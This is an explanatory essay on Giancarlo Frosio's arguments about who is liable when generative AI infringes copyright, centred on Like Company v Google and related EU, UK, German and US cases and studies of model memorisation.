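# Giancarlo Frosio on who is liable when generative AI infringes copyright

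## Frosio's writings and the parts of an infringement claim

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and code after training on very large collections of material, much of it under copyright. Since about 2023, authors, artists, news publishers and picture agencies have sued the companies behind these systems in several countries. Giancarlo Frosio, professor of intellectual property and technology law at Queen's University Belfast, has written about these suits from early on. He mainly argues that when a system's output infringes copyright, the person who typed the prompt should normally be liable, as long as the company that built the system took reasonable precautions.

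Frosio came to AI from the law of online intermediaries, which are companies such as hosting services, search engines and video platforms through which other people publish. The standing problem in that field is what such a company owes a rightholder when a user uploads something unlawful. According to his profile at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Frosio launched the World Intermediary Liability Map at the school and edited *The Oxford Handbook of Online Intermediary Liability* (2020). His CV also lists several studies of the EU rules on text and data mining, written with Christophe Geiger and Oleksandr Bulayenko, including one for the European Parliament in 2018, when the rules were still a proposal.

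Both lines of work inform Frosio's writing about AI. If a chatbot is like a hosting service, its operator is liable only for material it knows about or controls, but if the chatbot is more like a newspaper, the operator is liable for everything it produces. Frosio has spent much of his career studying hosting services, and he uses them as the starting point for his reasoning about chatbots.

### The three main texts

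Frosio (2023), in *Generative AI in Court*, begins with "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd without their involvement. In the abstract, dated 1 September 2023, he asks whether AI can infringe copyright by learning, whether its outputs can infringe, and whether it can be an author and own copyright. He relates these questions to lawsuits then pending, including Getty Images' claim against the image-generator company Stability AI and claims by visual artists and by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors. The chapter is the first in Routledge's 2024 collection *Recreating Creativity, Reinventing Inventiveness*. His CV lists his contribution to that book under a different title, "International Approaches to AI Authorship", so his main concern seems to have shifted from authorship to infringement while the book was in preparation. The abstract doesn't answer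 the questions, but it shows that by 2023 Frosio was already treating an AI system's learning separately from its outputs.

Frosio gives his own view of liability most directly in an interview with LawPod, a legal podcast. The episode's page is undated and gives the hosts' summary of the conversation, not a transcript. In that summary, Frosio describes AI laboratories as putting "neutral, general-purpose tools" on the market and says liability for an infringing output "should ideally sit with the user", provided that the developer has implemented standard safeguards. The word "ideally", which may be the hosts', leaves unclear whether he was describing current law or the law he would like to see.

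*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest argument. It analyses *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Frosio wrote the 39-page article, published in the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*, with Enrico Bonadio, Geiger, Andres Guadamuz, Stavroula Karapapa and Irini Stamatoudi, and no part is credited to Frosio alone. The journal received it on 3 March 2026, a week before the Court's hearing, and accepted it in July, so it could not take account of the advice the Court received in November.

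Google, the defendant's parent company, supported the research project behind the article. Frosio and his co-authors disclose this and declare that they worked in full academic independence. They say they relied only on public materials and had no access to internal logs, training data or model weights, so their description of how Gemini, Google's chatbot, works is "necessarily inferential". Their answers to the main questions before the Court all favour Google. But in both the introduction and the conclusion, they also say that creators must receive fair remuneration for the works on which AI depends, and they want this to be a binding obligation, which Google would be unlikely to support.

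The funding should not count for very much in assessing the legal reasoning, because anyone can check it against the judgments and directives it cites. The factual claims about Gemini need more care, because many of them rest on Google's own publications and no outsider can check them fully. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics founded in 2012, is a useful comparison because no stakeholder funds or instructs it. In its comment on the same case, it described the Hungarian court's reference as "factually murky" and urged the judges to be cautious.

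### How a model is trained and prompted

A developer first gathers a large body of text, removes duplicates and damaged files, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All of this involves copying, because a computer must store an article, if only briefly, to process it.

Training then consists of repeated predictions. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. After each round, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to values that would have made the error smaller. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode patterns of grammar, style and fact. The developer ends up with a huge array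 of numbers, and nobody can open it and read an article there.

A model can still output an article it was trained on. The training error is lowest when the model predicts the exact next token, so if a passage recurs thousands of times in the training data, the model may learn to predict all of it word for word. Memorisation is this capacity to produce passages or images from the training data nearly unchanged. Frosio and his co-authors accept that it happens but consider it rare and largely confined to famous or heavily duplicated material, such as poems and song lyrics.

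When a user types a prompt, the text goes into the context window, a temporary working memory for that conversation, and the model continues it one token at a time. The model's weights reflect nothing published after its training data ends (the "knowledge cut-off"), so many chatbots also use retrieval. They search when the question arrives, fetch relevant pages and place passages from them in the context window, and the model generates its answer using those passages. Lawyers and engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It allows a chatbot to summarise an article that was not in its training data.

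A claimant may look for a copy in the training data, the weights and the output. Courts have so far focused mostly on the training data, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026), a law firm's survey of the litigation. A system that uses retrieval may also make a short-lived copy of the page it fetches while producing its answer. That copy is part of producing the output, even though the user never sees it.

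### The legal terms

In copyright law, reproduction means copying a protected work, in whole or in part, which requires the rightholder's permission or an exception. A 2001 EU directive gives it a deliberately broad definition that includes indirect and temporary copies. Copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas. Anyone may report that a singer wants dolphins, for example, but a journalist's sentences about it are protected.

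If a developer has copied protected works to train a model, the next issue is whether an exception excuses the copying. In the EU, the main candidate is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which allows copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The United States has no equivalent rule and relies on fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the harm to the work's market. American publishers therefore cannot opt out in advance as European ones can, and have to argue about purpose and harm after the copying has taken place.

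EU courts decide whether an output copies a work by recognisability, that is, whether the work's original creative elements can be recognised in the output. US courts use substantial similarity, a test of whether the later work takes too much protected expression from the earlier one. Sharing a subject does not make one work a copy of another under either test.

Two further EU rights matter when the work is news. The right of communication to the public lets rightsholders control whether a work is transmitted or made available to an indeterminate and fairly large audience. It covers putting a work online for people to access when and where they choose. The press publishers' right, in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, lets news publishers control how internet services use their publications online. It does not cover hyperlinks, private or non-commercial uses by individuals, or "very short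 extracts", for which the directive sets no word limit.

Someone must then be liable for the infringement. Primary liability is responsibility for committing the infringing act oneself. In copyright it is generally strict, meaning the claimant need not prove intent or carelessness. Secondary liability is responsibility for another's infringement, usually because of knowledge, control or failure to act. A safe harbour is a statutory protection for online services that host users' material without knowing that it is unlawful. With generative AI, up to three parties could be liable: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who offers a service built on it, and the user who types the prompt. One company is often both developer and deployer, and is usually called the "provider".

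### *Like Company v Google*

Like Company runs several Hungarian news portals. On 21 July 2023 one of them, Balaton Környéke, published a 579-word article about Kozsó, a popular singer who hoped to introduce dolphins into Lake Balaton. Few other outlets had the details. Like Company, the claimant, then tested Google's chatbot as a user, with a prompt that named the portal and requested a summary, in Hungarian, of its article on the dolphin plan. The chatbot returned a detailed and accurate summary.

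Frosio and his co-authors find no evidence that the summary quoted the article directly, though the Hungarian court noted that the summary might be longer than the snippets the law usually allows. Like Company's claim covers more than that article. It alleges that Google copied its articles and made them available to the public from 13 June 2023, more than a month before the dolphin story appeared. The alleged period ends on 7 February 2024 in the co-authors' account, but on 31 May 2024 in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Google denies reproducing the articles or making them available, and argues that if it did reproduce them, either the text and data mining exception or a separate exception for temporary copies applies.

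Nobody outside Google knows exactly how the chatbot produced its summary. The co-authors think it most likely retrieved the article from the web, because the version they take to be at issue, Gemini 1.0, had a knowledge cut-off of February 2023, five months before the article came out. The inference is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main text of their paper suggests. They cite a list on the code-sharing site GitHub for the cut-off date, and part of their account of how Gemini searches the web relies on Google's description of its 2025 systems, which postdate the events in dispute. They treat it as a "technical fact" in the main text that Gemini 1.0 did not train on the article, but concede in an endnote that the public record does not show how the answer came about. The chatbot may have retrieved the page, the user may have pasted the article into the prompt, or the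 material may have come from another site that had copied it.

On 3 April 2025 the Hungarian court paused the case and sent four questions to the Court of Justice. In substance they are:

1. Does a chatbot's provider communicate a press publication to the public when the chatbot displays text that partly matches the publisher's pages and exceeds a very short extract?
2. Is training a language model an act of reproduction?
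3. If so, does the text and data mining exception cover it?
4. When a user's prompt refers to the text of a press publication and the chatbot displays some or all of that text, is it the provider who reproduces it?

The Court heard the parties on 10 March 2026. By then Like Company was complaining about Gemini and about Google Search and its AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's online record of the case, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser whose view does not bind the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He advised the Court to reject the second and third questions as hypothetical, but gave his views on training in case the judges disagreed. On the first and fourth questions, he concluded that a chatbot's retrieval and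 reuse of press articles can infringe the press publishers' right in certain circumstances.

In late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under deliberation. The judgment will settle how the Hungarian court, and any other national court with a similar problem, must interpret EU law. The Hungarian court will then have to decide whether Google infringed.

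## Whether training copies protected works, and whether the law excuses it

Frosio and his co-authors defend training with several arguments, so that if the Court of Justice rejects one, the developer can rely on another. They argue first that training reproduces nothing. If some copies made along the way do count as reproductions, they say, exceptions cover them, and the EU's AI Act confirms that the text and data mining exception extends to generative AI. Only a valid opt-out by the rightholder would change the result. The claim that training reproduces nothing is the boldest of these arguments, but developers need it least because the exception can protect them without it.

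### Adjusting the weights

The co-authors read the case law as limiting the 2001 directive's broad reproduction right to acts that fix protected expression, meaning they store the author's own choice and arrangement of words. They say training keeps patterns and discards nearly all of the wording. The Court has already refused copyright protection for software functionality, programming languages and data formats, and the co-authors put the regularities of language in the same class.

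They rely on three judgments. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspaper articles, then stored and printed 11-word extracts around its customers' search terms. The Court held that even 11 words may be a reproduction "in part" if they express the author's own intellectual creation. The co-authors stress that the company kept strings of text, whereas a model keeps numbers. *Pelham* (2019) concerned two seconds of a Kraftwerk recording that hip-hop producers had sampled. The Court said that a sample does not infringe the record producer's right if the new track alters it so much that it is unrecognisable to the ear. In *Mio/konektra* (2025), a dispute about furniture, the Court applied similar reasoning to applied art. The work's original creative elements must reappear recognisably in the later object, and a similar overall impression is not enough. The co-authors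 conclude that a model's weights are not a copy of a news article, because nobody can recognise the article in them.

Recognisability works well for comparing two finished things, such as two songs or two tables. *Infopaq* is closer to training because it dealt with copies made inside an automated process, but it is the least helpful of the three to developers. If an 11-word extract can be a reproduction, a whole article stored in a training set surely is one. The co-authors largely accept this. They define training narrowly, as adjusting weights, and treat gathering and storing texts as separate. But developers can't adjust the weights without first copying the texts, so a court that adopted this definition would still have to rule on those copies.

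The co-authors also compare training to human learning. They say that if weights were copies of everything that shaped them, a person who studied a book would infringe too. They cite *Bartz v Anthropic*, a US ruling of June 2025 that likened training to a reader learning to write, though they accept that its holding does not transfer to EU law. The comparison helps explain why copyright should not extend to style or general knowledge. It is less persuasive about copying, because a computer, unlike a person, cannot read a borrowed book without copying it.

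Other lawyers disagree. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), another article about the Like Company case, argues that training may involve reproduction under the 2001 directive. More importantly for the Court, Advocate General Szpunar concluded that using protected works to train a language model "involves acts of reproduction". His analysis covers both training and the stages before it.

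### The copies made along the way

The co-authors concede that training produces buffers, caches and batches of tokens that, "taken strictly", can amount to reproductions, but they rely on two exceptions. Article 5(1) of the 2001 directive exempts temporary copies that are transient or incidental and form an essential part of a technological process. The copies must also enable a lawful use or a transmission over a network, and have no independent economic significance. For copies that last longer, the co-authors rely on the text and data mining exception, which lets a developer keep copies for as long as the mining requires.

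Article 5(1) probably covers only a small part of the copying. In *Infopaq* the Court required the process to delete the copy automatically, without anyone having to decide to delete it. A cache that a computer clears within seconds easily qualifies, but a training corpus does not, since developers have good reasons to keep it, such as training the next model.

Article 5(1) also contains no opt-out. If it covered every copy made in training, developers would no longer need the text and data mining exception, so a publisher who opted out of mining would gain nothing. The co-authors avoid this result by saying that Article 5(1) applies where "no reservation is breached". That is a sensible way to reconcile the two exceptions, but Article 5(1) does not contain that condition.

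Guido Westkamp, of Queen Mary University of London and the University of Münster, objects to the emphasis on how long copies last. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models* (2026), he writes that duration "evidently says little about the relevant interests", such as whether the new product can replace the old one. This seems right as criticism of the policy, but a court applying Article 5(1) still has to consider duration because the legislature made it a condition.

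### Whether the mining exception covers generative AI

The 2019 directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this definition fairly easily. Article 3 provides an exception only for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, but the exception in Article 4 also covers commercial companies.

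The directive predates the boom in generative AI, so the co-authors look to the AI Act of 2024 for confirmation. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. Recital 105, in the Act's preamble, adds that developers may use mining extensively to retrieve and analyse the material on which generative models depend. The co-authors mistakenly attribute this recital to the 2019 directive, which has only 86 recitals. The error matters a little, because a recital in the AI Act shows only how the legislature understood the exception five years after creating it, not what it intended at the time.

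Article 53 is still good evidence for their position. A duty to respect opt-outs from the mining exception would make little sense if the exception never applied to training. But it does not follow that the exception covers every part of training, and under Recital 105, using protected content requires permission "unless relevant copyright exceptions and limitations apply". The co-authors regret that negotiators added the provision in the last round of talks, without an informed debate in the European Parliament.

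Scholars disagree about how far the exception goes. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional and EU law, described an "ongoing debate" over whether it applies to generative models at all. The co-authors say most scholars think it does. Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober argued the opposite in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (2024), a study for a German alliance of authors' organisations. In their view, mining extracts information from works, while generative training also exploits how authors express themselves. Eleonora Rosati, a professor at Stockholm University, also doubts that the exception covers all of generative training. Her research is cited in the Like Company case, according to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026).

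The objection that models retain expression exposes a weakness in the co-authors' layered defence. They argue that training is not reproduction because it keeps patterns rather than expression, and that it is mining for much the same reason. If a court accepted the objection, both arguments would be weaker. The second would be less affected because Article 4 expressly permits reproductions, but only those made for the purpose of mining.

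The Munich Regional Court has already divided the process in this way. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, it accepted that the exception can cover creating a training corpus, but not song lyrics that a model has memorised. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for the copyright blog IPKat, criticises the ruling for undermining the purpose of the exception. The co-authors go further and call the split contrary to the legislation. They want the exception to cover the entire process, including memorisation and the storage of parameters, and they cite the rule that lets a miner keep copies for as long as mining requires. That rule is a weak basis for the claim, because a company keeps selling access to a model long after it has finished analysing the training data.

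Szpunar largely agrees with the co-authors about the exception itself. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, he considers that it generally permits training on protected works. He also rejects an argument based on the three-step test, which confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Critics of generative training often rely on this test because a model can flood the market for the works it was trained on.

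Szpunar's view applies only if the developer has lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, which are large online collections of unlicensed books (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Publishers can also opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

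The Court may well not answer the training questions. Szpunar gave two reasons for rejecting them: nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The second reason matters because Like Company relies only on the press publishers' right, which is limited to online uses. Rijo reports that the company told the Court at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles.

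The European Copyright Society had already complained that the Hungarian reference mixes up training with the chatbot's use of articles. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had also called the mining question the "billion-euro question" but its connection with the facts "spurious at best". The co-authors are inconsistent. They warn against inviting the Court to decide matters the dispute does not require, but later call the case "an ideal vehicle" for settling how the exception applies to training. If the judges follow Szpunar, developers will have an influential opinion in their favour but no binding ruling, and national courts can go on disagreeing.

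### Opting out and paying creators

Once a rightholder has opted out, a commercial developer needs a licence to mine the work. For material online, the opt-out should be machine-readable, so that web crawlers can detect it. The co-authors point out that the EU has no common technical standard for opt-outs and no central register of them. It is also unclear whether a press publisher can opt out independently of the journalists who wrote the articles. Developers therefore cannot reliably tell which works they need a licence to mine, and rightholders cannot be sure that their opt-outs are valid.

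The European Commission ordered a feasibility study for a central register of opt-outs in January 2025, and the EU's intellectual property office opened a Copyright Knowledge Centre that November. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, calls for clear criteria and standardised, machine-readable opt-outs. Companies that train models and the people whose works they use would both benefit from an agreed format, even if they disagree about whether training should be allowed by default.

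A further difficulty is that companies can train models outside the EU and then sell them in the EU. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* reads Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires a compliance policy, as applying wherever the training took place. But that duty differs from a copyright claim, and Szpunar treated whether EU copyright law reaches training abroad as a separate issue.

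The co-authors expect rightholders to use opt-outs mainly as bargaining power to sell licences. They worry that start-ups could not afford to negotiate with so many owners, and that much of the licensing money would go to publishers and producers. Individual authors would have to renegotiate their contracts to get a share. The European Copyright Society also warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without settling creators' consent or how revenue is distributed.

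Small publishers may also have little power to bargain. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, but he says no competition authority has found this. An opt-out is of little use to a publisher that depends on Google for readers and fears losing them if it opts out.

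For these reasons the co-authors are interested in "permitted-but-paid" schemes, which would let developers use works without asking but require them to pay. Collective management organisations, which already collect and distribute royalties for many kinds of use, could handle the payments. The co-authors say these proposals "deserve close attention" but do not choose a particular scheme or rate. As they read current law, creators have no right to payment for training unless they have opted out and sold a licence. The payment they support would therefore need new legislation, and until that passed, a developer that won on their arguments would owe nothing.

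### Fair use in the United States

Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that more than one hundred lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright are pending. American courts generally start from the fact that the developer copied the works and ask whether fair use excuses the copying. They can therefore consider the developer's purpose and the harm to authors' markets without first deciding whether a model's weights contain expression.

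In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held that the training was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it used the books for a new purpose. The authors did not allege that Claude's output copied them. Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and discard the paper. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, which he held was not excused by fair use. He rejected the argument that Claude would harm the market for the authors' books by helping people write competing ones, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

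Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, November 2026). Anthropic had already won on the training itself, so the settlement shows why the source of the copies matters. Szpunar's requirement of lawful access leads to a similar result in the EU, although he relied on the wording of an exception, while Alsup weighed the fair use factors.

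Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v Meta*, a claim by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, about Meta's Llama models. Meta won, mainly because the authors had made the wrong arguments. Chhabria rejected their arguments that Llama could repeat small pieces of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. He thought it a much stronger argument that a model can produce so many competing works that it dilutes the market for the originals, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this. Meta had also taken books from shadow libraries, which Chhabria treated as relevant but not decisive. He said that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that his decision affected only these thirteen authors.

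Chhabria also criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little effort. This disagreement considerably weakens the support that Frosio and his co-authors draw from *Bartz*.

The first appeals court ruling went against the developer. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the case, *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Intelligence*, which the Third Circuit decided on 29 September 2026. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The court held that 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, short summaries of points of law, were original enough for copyright protection, and that using them to train a competing system was not fair use.

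ROSS's tool showed its users judicial opinions, not the headnotes. The co-authors place the risk of infringement mainly in a model's output, and under that approach ROSS would have had a good defence. The Third Circuit was more concerned that ROSS had built the tool to compete with Westlaw. The judgment is a limited precedent for chatbots because, as The Rio Times notes, the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI. Its reasoning would still be useful to a publisher suing over a chatbot that replaces its articles.

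Two of the disputes Frosio discussed in 2023 have since moved forward. Silverman's claim against Meta became part of *Kadrey*, and her separate claim against OpenAI joined the combined litigation in New York. That litigation was still pending, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026). In *Andersen v Stability AI*, the visual artists' case, Judge William Orrick refused in August 2024 to dismiss the main copyright claims. He had to assume that the artists' allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether training image generators on their work is fair use.

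## Whether a model or its output contains a copy

Even if a court finds that training a model was lawful, the developer can still lose an infringement case if the model or its output contains a copy of a protected work. Frosio's view of liability depends partly on where that copy is. A copy in the weights exists before anyone types a prompt, so the developer can hardly blame a user for it. If the copy appears only in an output, the developer can still argue that the user is responsible.

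Frosio and his co-authors want courts to look at outputs. They define memorisation as keeping "concrete snippets rather than only abstract patterns". They think it is rare and that developers can reduce it further, for example by removing duplicates from the training data, which cut word-for-word copying about tenfold in one experiment they cite. They conclude that "the proof lies solely in the output" because nobody can inspect a model's weights and see which works it has memorised.

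### How much models memorise

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used to train their models. Half the books were a random sample. The rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

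Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant against Meta.

These percentages are the share of each book that falls within 50-token passages the model would reproduce exactly at least once in a thousand attempts. That threshold is meaningful because exact wording is very unlikely to appear by chance. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would complete a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). As a check, the researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama's training had ended. Nothing in those books reached the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

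Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models usually lack. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025, more than a year ago. Most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of a book, but for the same *Harry Potter* book they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted long, nearly word-for-word passages that the systems actually generated, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those for Llama.

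The co-authors discuss this study but wrongly say that its results required thousands of prompts designed to get past security filters. Gemini and Grok reproduced text without any attempt to defeat their safeguards, and GPT-4.1, the system that did take thousands of attempts, produced the least. The mistake matters because Gemini is the product at issue in *Like Company*, and the co-authors rely on Google's own reports that its models rarely repeat their training data. Their claim that this is a poor way to get a free book is better supported, since recovering a whole one often cost the researchers more than $100.

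Memorisation is therefore "rare" for the average passage, but not for every work. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A claimant sues over a particular work, so a low average is no defence if the model has memorised that work. But most authors would struggle to show that a model contains their books, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are badly suited to such claims.

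Fame explains much of the variation between books, as the co-authors say, but it doesn't explain the variation between models. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices evidently make a difference, which supports the claim that developers can reduce memorisation but doesn't show that they will.

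The co-authors' point about proof also needs a qualification, because an output that repeats a book word for word is evidence about the model's weights too. If the chatbot did not retrieve the passage and the user did not supply it, the wording can only have come from the model. The co-authors rightly say that one such output does not prove that the model contains every work in its training data, but it is good evidence about the work it reproduces.

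### *Getty Images* and *GEMA*

In November 2025, an English court and a German court ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights can be a copy. The English court ruled for the developer and the German court ruled against one, although the two rulings are easier to reconcile than their opposite outcomes suggest.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Smith (2025) had to decide much less than Getty had originally asked. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability AI had taken millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts said to produce infringing images and so given Getty most of what it could have won.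 Getty's database rights claim depended on the other two and was dropped as well.

The remaining copyright claim was for "secondary infringement", which in UK law means dealing in infringing copies, for instance by importing them. It is separate from secondary liability for what users do. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion does not store its photographs. But UK law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty argued that this was true of the model's weights. Smith agreed that an "article" could be something intangible, such as a model. She rejected the rest of the argument because an infringing copy must be a copy, and this model had never contained one.

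Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with forms of the Getty or iStock watermarks, and Smith found infringement in a few examples. She stressed that these findings were historical and very limited. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary copyright infringement.

Frosio and his co-authors read more into the judgment than it contains. They say the court's focus "remained on whether, in concrete instances, the output reached users" as recognisable copies. Smith did not decide whether it had, because Getty had withdrawn its claim about outputs. Her ruling supports the narrower claim that a model containing no copy is not an infringing copy. She did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised a work.

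The Munich Regional Court had to decide whether OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos". ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. Because the lyrics were long and the outputs closely matched the originals, the court ruled out coincidence and concluded that the models had memorised them.

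The Munich court held that this made the weights a reproduction. EU law covers copying "in any form", so it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as numerical values spread across the model. A work can be fixed in a medium even if people need a machine to perceive it. The court also held that the outputs infringed copyright.

The court held that the text and data mining exception did not cover the memorised lyrics. It reasoned that the copies made to assemble and analyse a training corpus do not threaten a songwriter's market, but that memorising a whole lyric goes beyond extracting information and allows the model to output the lyric itself. Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

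Smith proceeded on the basis that the model contained no copy, whereas the Munich court found that there was one. A judge could accept both rulings because they differ more about the facts than about the law.

### The objections to *GEMA*

The co-authors make three main criticisms of the Munich ruling. They say that it treats evidence of memorisation as proof that works are stored inside a model "as such", that it wrongly divides training into stages, and that the court should have referred the question to the Court of Justice. Frosio also criticised the ruling under his own name in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part post for the Kluwer Copyright Blog in December 2025. In the subtitle, he writes that the decision "freezes doctrine and chills AI".

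Referring questions to the Court of Justice would have been sensible, since the case depended on EU law, but a regional court whose decisions can be appealed does not have to do so. The criticism about storage is stronger against people who cite *GEMA* as proof that every model contains all its training data, because the court's finding concerned only nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce.

The co-authors also argue that training discards verbatim detail, so a model regenerates a text instead of retaining it. But an MP3 file also discards detail and stores a song as numbers, and it is still a copy. A better argument for developers is that an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while a model may produce a lyric only for some prompts and with some probability. The law is unsettled on how high that probability must be for the model to count as containing a copy. For *Harry Potter*, the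 share of the book that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce falls from about 96% to 43% if a passage counts only when it appears at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues accept that their one-in-a-thousand threshold may suit scientists better than courts.

Two of the co-authors' claims are also in tension. They say that weights do not hold expression, but they also want the mining exception to cover memorisation. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but the co-authors justify the exception by saying that training extracts patterns "rather than expressive form", which isn't true when a model memorises lyrics.

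The position would be more consistent if its proponents conceded that weights contain copies of the few works a model has memorised, and then asked the law to tolerate those copies where the developer took reasonable precautions. That would fit Frosio's general emphasis on safeguards. But Article 4 has no such exception, so creating one would probably require new legislation or a generous reading by the Court.

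### The dolphin summary

Memorisation probably played no part in the summary at the centre of *Like Company*, because the article being summarised appeared five months after the model's reported training cut-off. The co-authors infer that Gemini retrieved the article, though they cannot be certain, and Advocate General Szpunar also presumes that the chatbot used Like Company's articles when answering. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that Google's counsel said at the hearing that a statistical system could never completely exclude memorisation, but that there was no evidence of it in this case.

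The co-authors argue that the copy made during retrieval can be excused both because it is transient and because retrieving an article to summarise it is "automated analysis" and therefore text and data mining. Even if they are right, the mining exception permits only reproductions, not making the article available to the public, so the text that users see must be assessed separately.

#### Recognisable expression or only facts

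Since the facts about Kozsó's plan are free to use, the chatbot's summary can infringe only if it also copies some of the article's wording or other original expression. The co-authors think it did not, because they see no evidence of direct quotation and regard a summary in different words as a new text. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being about chatbot text "partially identical" to the publisher's website, though this may not refer to the dolphin answer in particular. The Hungarian court will have to compare the article with the answer.

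The co-authors' article is also unclear about how much wording the chatbot must take to infringe. They first say that the press publishers' right protects only text used word for word, but later accept that nearly verbatim text, or a string of distinctive phrases, could also infringe. The later position fits the recognisability test better, because an author's choices can survive a few changed words.

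They have good reason to resist anything broader, because the press publishers' right does not require a publication to be original. Without some limit, it could give publishers control over information that copyright leaves free. According to the preamble to the 2019 directive, the right does not extend to "mere facts" and should have the same scope as the corresponding rights in copyright.

#### Very short extracts

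If the answer reproduces some of the article, Google can still argue that it took only a very short extract. The co-authors compare chatbot summaries with the snippets that search engines display under a link, and they think both help readers decide whether to open the article. They add that if a display falls within the exclusion for very short extracts, a publisher should not be able to challenge it under the general right of communication to the public instead.

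Like Company argues that Gemini's answers exceed the limit and harm its advertising revenue, according to *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It also complains that the summary was so thorough that users no longer needed to visit its site, according to *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik.

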